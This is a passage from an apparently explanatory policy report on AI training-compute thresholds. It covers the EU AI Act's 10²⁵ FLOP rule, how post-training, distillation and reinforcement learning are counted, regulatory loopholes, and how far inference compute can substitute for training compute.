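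Whether a relative threshold is better depends on the source of the danger. It makes sense to concentrate on the few models at the frontier if the main worry is something nobody has seen before, but if the worry is a specific dangerous skill, the size of other companies' models is irrelevant. If every developer used ten times as much compute, a relative threshold would cover the same number of models as before, even though all of them had become more capable.

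### The EU has not yet changed its number

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should catch models at the frontier. The Commission's duty to update the threshold is less clear about whether to raise or lower it. Article 51, as the European Parliament adopted it, gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and cheaper computing is a reason to raise it.

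The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the law. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. But by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In September, after enforcement had begun, Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as in force.

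The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all 77 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 came under the Act, the unit would have about one staff member for every two models. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would leave 24 models, with about three times as much staff time for each. The other 53 would face the systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designated them individually, although some would probably be more capable than any model available when the EU chose its threshold.

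## What does post-training do to a compute count?

Until about 2024, post-training added so few operations that counting pre-training alone gave almost the same total. Post-training could still make a model much more capable, so two models with nearly equal counts could differ widely in capability. Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning, and in some models it now uses compute comparable to pre-training. Whether a model exceeds a threshold therefore depends more than it used to on which operations the rule counts.

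### What each method adds

Fine-tuning on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, takes the same 6N operations per token as pre-training, so it uses less compute only because it uses fewer tokens. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training. Some methods use far less. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one in each pair more likely. The research institute AllenAI used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to do this for Tülu 405B, an 80,000th of the model's original training compute, and the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

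In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts at a task and then learns from them. Writing an attempt is inference, so for a model with N parameters it takes 2N operations per token, and learning from the attempt takes 6N more. If the developer trains on every attempt, writing accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer trains on only the best tenth, each token used for training requires 20N operations of writing and 6N of training, so writing accounts for 77%. Developers also pay for the tasks. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments, simulated settings where the model practises.

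A developer can make synthetic data by having a strong model write many solutions to a problem and discarding the wrong ones, then train on the rest. Erben and colleagues describe a small model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, using about 2% as much compute as its original training.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The outputs can be finished text or the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next token. The probabilities contain more information because they also show which other tokens were nearly as likely. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) cite experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and others that suggest distillation can reduce compute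 by up to a factor of ten.

### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) express such improvements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They measure how a model trained with compute C scores with the new technique, then estimate C′, the training compute a model without the technique would need to reach the same score. The gain is C′/C.

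For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, while the fine-tuning added only about 0.1% to Toolformer's compute. Other techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed show how widely the gains vary:

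| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a teacher's detailed explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on mathematics | 10% |
| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% |

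These figures date from before reasoning models. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' results without running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain applies only to the tests used to measure it. Ten times as much pre-training improves a model at most tasks, while access to a calculator mainly helps with arithmetic. A regulator therefore couldn't correct a compute count by multiplying it by the gain. For InstructGPT, the corrected figure could be the original count or 3,900 times as much, depending on the test.

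### Reinforcement learning catches up with pre-training

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most language models used to be trained with 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. This changed in about September 2024 with reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. This would reduce both training costs and the compute count by about 90%.

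Epoch AI thinks post-training methods are why OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it at tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI could not yet apply these methods at GPT-4.5's scale, and competition left it little time to experiment. A compute threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the stronger GPT-5.

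In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that this reversal would be temporary and that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months.

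xAI's Grok 4 had already reached about that point. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, relays reports that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, and puts the reinforcement learning at about 10²⁶ FLOP. An equal split of Grok 4's estimated total of 5 × 10²⁶ would give 2.5 × 10²⁶ for each.

Part of the gap between these figures could come from the difference between chip time and operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference. At the midpoints of those ranges, a chip performs half as many operations per hour in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. If xAI split its chip time equally between the two, reinforcement learning would account for about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations of the total. An inspector who estimated compute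 from chip-hours at pre-training speeds would overstate the reinforcement learning compute by a factor of two.

Researchers disagree about how much this compute improves capability. Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute the major recent gains to larger reinforcement learning runs. Ord thinks Grok 4 improved little for the amount spent and suggests that reinforcement learning may be extremely inefficient at that scale. Epoch AI replies that data on how reinforcement learning scales are scarce, that the methods have probably become more efficient, and that they can teach a model tasks it could not do before with any amount of inference. A legal threshold counts every operation equally, but the first $2 million of reinforcement learning may add far more capability than the last $200 million.

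In a newer case, Cursor's model Composer 1.5, reinforcement learning may have used more compute than pre-training the base model. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, disclosed this. If other developers do the same, a count that covers only pre-training will miss more than half of the total.

### Which operations count

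The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should calculate cumulative compute for the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. As a general rule, a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the developer discards before training. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

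The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run until people stop using it. If the developer continues to train the model after release, the new compute counts toward its total. A developer whose model starts below the threshold has to keep monitoring that total in case an update takes the model over the threshold.

Erben and colleagues, who advised the Commission before it published the guidelines, also propose counting by default, but with a narrower test. They would include a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state. Attempts in reinforcement learning meet the second condition because they reflect what the model can do at that moment. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic text that could equally well train another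 model. They regard such text as more like a dataset than a part of training, and point out that nobody can tell from a finished dataset how many samples its makers rejected.

California's law counts later modifications as well as the original training, but doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
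| Attempts written during reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |
| Writing private synthetic data | Counts, with rejected samples | Doesn't count if reusable | Unclear |
| Writing public synthetic data | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if reusable | Unclear |
| Training a teacher model | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Unclear |
| Failed experiments | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Unclear |

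The Commission's rule follows the source of a model's capabilities more closely, since synthetic data is often useful because it was filtered from a large number of samples. The rule is also harder to check. It exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text, so a developer can publish its synthetic data and exclude the compute used to generate it from the count, even though the student model is just as capable.

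Leaving out failed experiments excludes a great deal of compute. Epoch AI, citing media reports, writes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users. Lessons from those experiments can make the final run more efficient, which lowers the count for a model of the same capability.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out minor techniques that together used less than 20% of the total, unless officials asked for the details.

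### When another company modifies the model

Many companies modify models that others have trained. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, only if it changes the model significantly. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that modifies a large model can therefore use more compute before it becomes a provider than one that modifies a small model.

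If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class. For other general-purpose models it is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a third of the 10²³ FLOP at which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose.

The Commission expected few modifications to pass the one-third threshold in 2025, but reinforcement learning on the scale of Composer 1.5 could easily do so. A company that used more compute on reinforcement learning than another developer had used on pre-training would be at three times the threshold. The result could still depend on how compute is counted, because for models outside the systemic-risk class, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. This may exclude much of the compute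 used to generate the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning.

### A model updated in small steps

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then improves it with a series of updates of 5 × 10²³ FLOP each. After two updates the total is 10²⁵ FLOP, which is not "greater than" the EU threshold. The third update brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is. The two-week period for notifying the Commission could start when the developer plans the third update, or earlier.

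Now suppose another company makes the updates. Each one uses 5.6% of the original compute, far below a third. The guidelines don't say whether to add successive modifications. If officials add them, six updates come to exactly a third and the seventh makes the company a provider. The company never becomes one if they judge each update separately. In both cases, the third update takes the combined compute past 10²⁵, but no one is clearly responsible for a model of that size, because the original developer didn't make the updates and the modifier is not yet a provider.

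If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, its limit is instead 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The first update already exceeds that limit, so the modifier becomes a provider, though only with the basic duties.

The table also applies two proposals from researchers to the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues proposed the 20% allowance, and Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

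| Rule | Update that triggers it | Total compute by then |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original developer | 3rd | 1.05 × 10²⁵ |
| EU, another company, updates added together | 7th | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| EU, another company, updates judged separately | None | No limit |
| EU, another company that can't estimate the original compute | 1st | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 20% allowance | 5th | 1.15 × 10²⁵ |
| 15% rule | 3rd | 1.05 × 10²⁵ |
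| California, original developer | 183rd | 1.005 × 10²⁶ |

None of these rules depends on what the updates do. Three updates add 17% to the model's compute. If they only continue pre-training, the improvement will be small, but if they turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, they could be worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on some tests.

### How inference becomes training compute

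When a model's answers become training data, a flow of inference adds to the next model's stock of training compute. Ord describes how a developer could do this in a loop. The developer gives a model extra inference compute so that it produces better answers, trains a successor to give answers of that quality without the extra compute, and then repeats the process with the successor.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. Its neural network began by playing at random. For each move, a search program ran the network thousands of times and found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then made the network more likely to choose such moves, and the next round of search used the improved network. Ord calculates that AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 rounds over 29 million games. The final network played at a professional level even without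 search, and adding search made it far stronger than any human.

Most of the compute went into producing the games. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and that training on the move took 10¹¹. A count limited to weight updates would have missed 99.8% of the total. The rule Erben and colleagues propose would include the search, because the moves depended on the state of the network at the time.

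For language models, the result depends more on the counting rule. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters was originally trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then writes 10¹³ tokens of worked solutions, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its developer trains it further on the best tenth, which takes another 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Two such rounds bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the Commission's guidelines, just above the EU threshold. If the solutions could also train other models, Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to write them and count only 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

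The same 10¹³ tokens would not count if the model had generated them for customers and nobody had trained on them. The Commission's guidelines don't address the case where a developer later trains on answers that a model first generated for customers.

Ord is unsure whether the loop would work for language models. In Go, the rules determine who has won, but most writing and advice has no such check. The gains might soon level off, or each round might need a larger model. Ord also has doubts because, as of October 2025, no company was known to have used the method successfully on a language model.

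Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looks for signs of the loop while studying a proposed treaty that would limit post-training separately. One sign is that developers increasingly train smaller models on more data. For any training budget, one mix of parameters and tokens gives the lowest prediction error, and this mix is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a DeepMind model. Models have been shrinking by 42% a year relative to that optimum. A smaller model costs more to train to a given quality but less to run, which suits a developer that wants to produce a lot of synthetic data.

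Running costs are also falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year. This estimate is very uncertain. A weighted average gives a factor of 32,000, but this drops to 27 if one threshold is excluded because an early and very expensive reasoning model distorts it.

Both trends would make the loop cheaper, but both would also appear if developers only wanted to serve customers at lower cost. Ruiloba Portilla therefore concludes that the preconditions are in place but that the data are not enough to tell whether any company is running the loop. Better evidence would be a developer's own figures for how much of its training data earlier models had written and how much each successor improved as a result. If the loop is running, it will also become harder to see in compute counts as inference gets cheaper,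 because part of the fall in cost comes from smaller models and better methods, which need fewer operations to write the same data.

### Loopholes and proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways a developer could get a more capable model than its compute count suggests: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding one, and spending more inference compute on each answer, which requires no training.

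They were concerned that President Biden's order, since revoked, left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. They chose 15% as the threshold above which it should count because, according to a well-known scaling law, 14.4% more training compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. This threshold would exempt the many people who make small changes to public models. But the scaling law describes pre-training on general data. Toolformer, at 0.1%, would fall far below the threshold despite its large gains on some tests.

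Reuse covers distillation and similar methods. A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student model that stays below. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either applying the law to every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU. The Commission adopted neither proposal in its guidelines, published five months later, and excluded the compute used to train a teacher.

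Epoch AI also asks whether a student's total should include the compute used to train its teacher. Including it would give a student that used 10²³ FLOP to learn from a teacher trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP almost the same count as the teacher, even if the student were much weaker. Developers also often don't know how much compute another company used to train its model. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a training dataset whose makers used 17 models, many of them from companies that hadn't disclosed their compute. Because the web now contains a lot of text written by AI, a strict rule for counting teachers' compute could apply to almost any new model.

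A tenfold lower threshold avoids these problems but relies on a rough average. If distillation saved only 60% of the compute, a student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That ordinary model would be well below the EU threshold, so the law would treat the student more strictly.

Expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger version, which learns faster than a model trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of 20–76% and propose lowering the EU threshold to between 2 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for expanded models. The Commission's guidelines partly address this problem by counting the compute used to train any weights a developer builds into a new model. A developer can't stay below the threshold by treating the original training and the expansion as separate models, but any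 compute the method saves still lowers the total.

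## How far can inference compute stand in for training compute?

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it use more compute on each task. Unlike inference that produces training data, this compute adds nothing to any model's training total, so rules for counting post-training compute don't cover it. If inference could replace training without limit, a small model below a legal threshold could do anything a large one can. Research so far suggests that the two are interchangeable only within a range, which varies greatly by task.

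### Ways to use more compute on a task

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer. A model that writes out intermediate steps can break a problem into parts and detect its own mistakes. Each extra token takes another 2N FLOP, so a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before a 500-token answer uses 21 times as much compute as one that answers directly.

Another method is repeated sampling, in which the model attempts the same task k times and a person or program selects the best attempt. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is now the chance of success per attempt. This is the same formula as for the chance of at least one accident in many agent-hours. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and 99% in 100.

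In practice the gain is usually smaller, because problems differ in difficulty. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that putting an average success rate into the formula overestimates pass@k. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test 20% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, for which the formula gives a 65% success rate with ten attempts, but the true figure is 45%.

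Somebody also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. This is easy when the answer is a computer program that can be tested, and hard when it is medical advice. Without a way to check, a user can take the most common answer, but this fails if the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right.

Agents use extra compute by working in many steps, which lets them recover from errors that would ruin a single answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential scaling, which extends one attempt, from parallel scaling, which adds separate attempts. Agents can do both. Some of their improvement comes from the software built around the model rather than from compute. *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains* lists this software as a separate source of capability.

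### Curves of equal capability

A chart can show training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both in orders of magnitude. The combinations that reach the same test score form a roughly L-shaped curve of equal capability. The curve slopes downwards in the middle because a model with more training needs less inference. It is almost vertical at the left because a model with too little training never reaches the score, however long it runs. It flattens at the right because even the best-trained model needs some compute to answer.

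Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated the slope in a 2023 report. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb: each technique can save about one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference, at a cost of somewhat more than one order of magnitude in the other. Ruiloba Portilla gives their price for saving one order of magnitude of training as one to two of inference. The range varied widely by technique:

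| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Repeated sampling, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

They had no figure for step-by-step reasoning, the method behind today's reasoning models, so later researchers had to test whether the rule also applied to it.

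A developer trains a model once but runs inference for every task, so whether replacing training compute with inference compute saves compute overall depends on the number of tasks. In Epoch AI's example, a developer uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on running the model. Training with 10 units instead could cut inference to 10, for a total of 20 instead of 101. A company with many customers therefore has a reason to use more compute on training, while someone with a few difficult tasks would do better to run a model trained with less compute for longer.

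Plans for inference also affect which model is worth training. Roberts and colleagues compared 106 small models on eight simple tasks with the same inference budget, so a model half the size got twice as many attempts. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than the customary 20 tokens per parameter. Two models with equal training compute can therefore gain different amounts from repeated sampling, even though they fall on the same side of any training-compute threshold. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the forecasts for training runs as large as 10²⁵ FLOP are extrapolations.

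### The exchange rate in reasoning models

To test the 2023 rule on recent models, Ruiloba Portilla combined Artificial Analysis's published test results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

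Scores rose with the number of tokens, but by less and less, and eventually levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher with the same number of tokens. Returns diminished for models released in every half-year period, but newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and usually kept improving up to higher token counts.

These curves join results from different models, most of which ran at only one or a few settings, so they don't show where any single model stops improving. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so the curve for an easy test flattens even if more compute would still raise scores on a harder one. The data cover single runs, so they leave out repeated sampling, the technique with the widest range in the 2023 estimates.

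Ruiloba Portilla estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The evidence is that models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. But those token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25.

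The true figure could be further from 1.4 than this correction suggests. Each group of models covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so typical members of the two groups could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. Replacing one order of magnitude of training compute would then take between 0.8 and 2.3 orders of magnitude of inference compute.

Token counts are also not FLOP counts, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. If developers increase parameters and data at the same rate, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters and uses about a third as much compute per token. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only 4.5 times as much compute, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude more. Substituting inference for training would therefore take less compute than the token counts suggest.

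Differences in release dates could have the opposite effect. The token counts appear to be totals for the whole 198-question test. If each model answered every question once, the larger models used about 560 tokens per question and the smaller ones about 8,100. An answer of 560 tokens leaves little room for reasoning, so the comparison may partly be between older large models that answered directly and newer small models that had learned to reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates sixfold yearly progress in algorithms. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match one trained a year earlier with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of the saving that Ruiloba Portilla attributes to extra tokens could then come from better training methods.

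### Two models released on the same day

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, so comparing them largely avoids this problem. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. It has 5.1 billion active parameters and the smaller one has 3.6 billion, so each token it generates takes only about 1.4 times as much compute.

The larger model scored higher at every token budget Ruiloba Portilla compared, but the gain from extra tokens varied greatly. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one for each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer service, the smaller model gained more. Each model's gain on each test comes from only two results, one at low reasoning effort and one at high, so a little random variation can greatly change the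 ratio between the two models' gains, especially if the smaller model barely improved.

The larger model tended to have a bigger advantage on harder tests. If that pattern is real, extra inference compute widens the gap between large and small models on hard tasks, so it is a poor substitute for training compute there. Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that substitution is most effective on harder tasks doesn't follow from this result.

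Two papers based on simplified mathematical models also suggest that inference is a weaker substitute on hard tasks. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), more training makes the success rate rise faster with repeated attempts, until the effect levels off. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy enough and a reliable judge picks the answer, but the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

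### Long tasks and large token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs the same model with different token budgets, which gives more direct evidence of what extra inference does for a fixed set of weights. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that across a set of security tasks, each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. The average run at the 50 million limit cost about $10.

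Steady gains per doubling are compatible with the diminishing returns that Ruiloba Portilla found. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens gives the same improvement as going from 1 million to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens.

Models also appear able to handle longer tasks when given a larger token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of security task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. At the lower budget, AISI had found that the length doubled every 4.7 months as developers released new models. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so raising the budget had about the same effect as 13 months of progress. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because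 newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

Longer tasks need more tokens, even when a model is capable of them. For 289 software and security tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would take with the fewest tokens any agent had needed. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions and a week-long task took billions. A small budget therefore stops an agent before it can finish the longest tasks, even if the model is able to do them. Some of the improvement from larger budgets reveals ability the model already had from training, rather than making up for training it lacked.

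The effect of extra inference compute differs sharply between fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over results at the upper end of the usual budget.

| Test | Token budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
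| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The small gains in the two software tests are weak evidence of a limit, because the usual budgets were already large and neither doubled. HealthBench is more informative, since a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems.

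How a model uses its tokens can matter as much as how many it gets. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same HealthBench token budget among ten separate attempts, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam it rose from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. These figures count a success if any attempt was good enough, so they assume that someone can identify the successful attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, compared with 9 when it wasn't. Newer models gained less from parallel attempts because they more often reached the answer in one long attempt.

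### Fewer copies, but more models within reach

Ord considers what would happen if developers got most further improvements from inference. If each task took a hundred times as much compute, a data center that could run 230,000 agents on ordinary reasoning could run the equivalent of only 2,300. A new model would then have less effect on the world in its first weeks, and the first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people. For a fixed number of chips, more inference compute per task makes each use more capable but lowers exposure.

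Having the weights would also matter less to anyone who wants to use a model on a large scale. If inference makes up most of the total cost, stealing the weights or downloading open ones saves them little.

Rare, high-stakes uses are different because someone who needs only a few good answers can use far more inference on each. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has 32 billion active parameters. A 500-token answer takes 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP. Ten thousand times that would take one H100 about 13 minutes at 40% of its peak speed. A billion such answers a day would require about 9 million H100s. If the model can make good use of that much compute, limits on chips can therefore restrict mass use of this kind but not a few dangerous requests.

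Ord suggests that it might. In one example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷. An earlier version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a formula for such estimates:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

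Four orders of magnitude of inference then add 2.8 to the original 24, for a total of 26.8, close to 27. But of the techniques in the 2023 table, only repeated sampling, when checking answers takes little compute, covers a thousandfold difference in training, and it needs a million times as much inference, not 10,000. Combining techniques might extend the range. As evidence of rapid progress, Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Since these are different models, the comparison doesn't show that either one can improve across such a range.

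In February 2025, Ord predicted that rapid growth in inference would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. By October, he had revised this to "potentially undermine" and added that governments need not abandon the thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models will probably still be among them.

The February essay also explains why legislators can't simply add inference compute to the threshold. Existing thresholds are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A model's training compute is the same for every user, but one customer may run it for a second and another for a week, so a total that included inference would put the same weights above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

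Ord expects export controls and the monitoring of large data centers to become less effective too, because developers can spread inference over many sites. But a limit on total capacity becomes stricter when each task takes more compute. The US limit of 12 million TPP on chips rented to certain companies allows up to 30,000 agents, but if each task took a hundred times as much compute, they would finish only as much work as 300 do now.

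### How firm the limit set by training is

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute limits how much inference can add, which would keep thresholds useful. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* also describes the tradeoff between training and inference compute as limited, often to a few orders of magnitude even when developers combine methods. That is still a wide range for a law with a single threshold. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and by 2025 hundreds of models had already passed 10²³, two orders of magnitude lower.

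Nobody has found the upper limit for the latest models. AISI tested models on long security tasks with budgets of up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably keep improving with larger budgets. The limit may also depend on more than training compute. Newer models gain more from large budgets, but they differ from older ones in both post-training and total compute, and AISI's published results don't separate the two effects.

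*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, ICML 2026) argues that extended inference already lets developers match leading models while staying below the thresholds. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a model below the EU threshold can be highly capable. It is weaker evidence that extended inference explains the match, because o1 also reasons at length. DeepSeek may have caught up through more efficient training.

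Caparelli Piochi also argues that safety tests at a fixed reasoning budget can't show how a model will behave when customers run it with a larger budget. AISI's results support this. A third concern is that auditors often can't see a model's reasoning, or can't trust that the visible reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Caparelli Piochi wants developers to declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for each call to the model, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep logs of the reasoning in high-risk uses. But a limit per call would miss much of the problem, because an agent can make hundreds of calls for one task and a user can repeat a request indefinitely. Developers also can't enforce a limit on open-weight models that other people run.

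Inference scaling does little to weaken a threshold meant only for the most capable models of the day, because the largest models benefit from it at least as much as smaller ones on hard tasks. For a threshold meant to catch every model with a given capability, legislators have to assume some inference budget. Under Ord's formula, using ten times as much inference compute has about the same effect as using five times as much training compute. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP set for ordinary use would have to fall to 2 × 10²⁴ to catch models running with ten times the usual inference, and to 4 × 10²³ to catch those running with a hundred times. As inference gets cheaper, more people can afford those larger budgets.

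## What do users, tokens and agent-hours reveal about risk?

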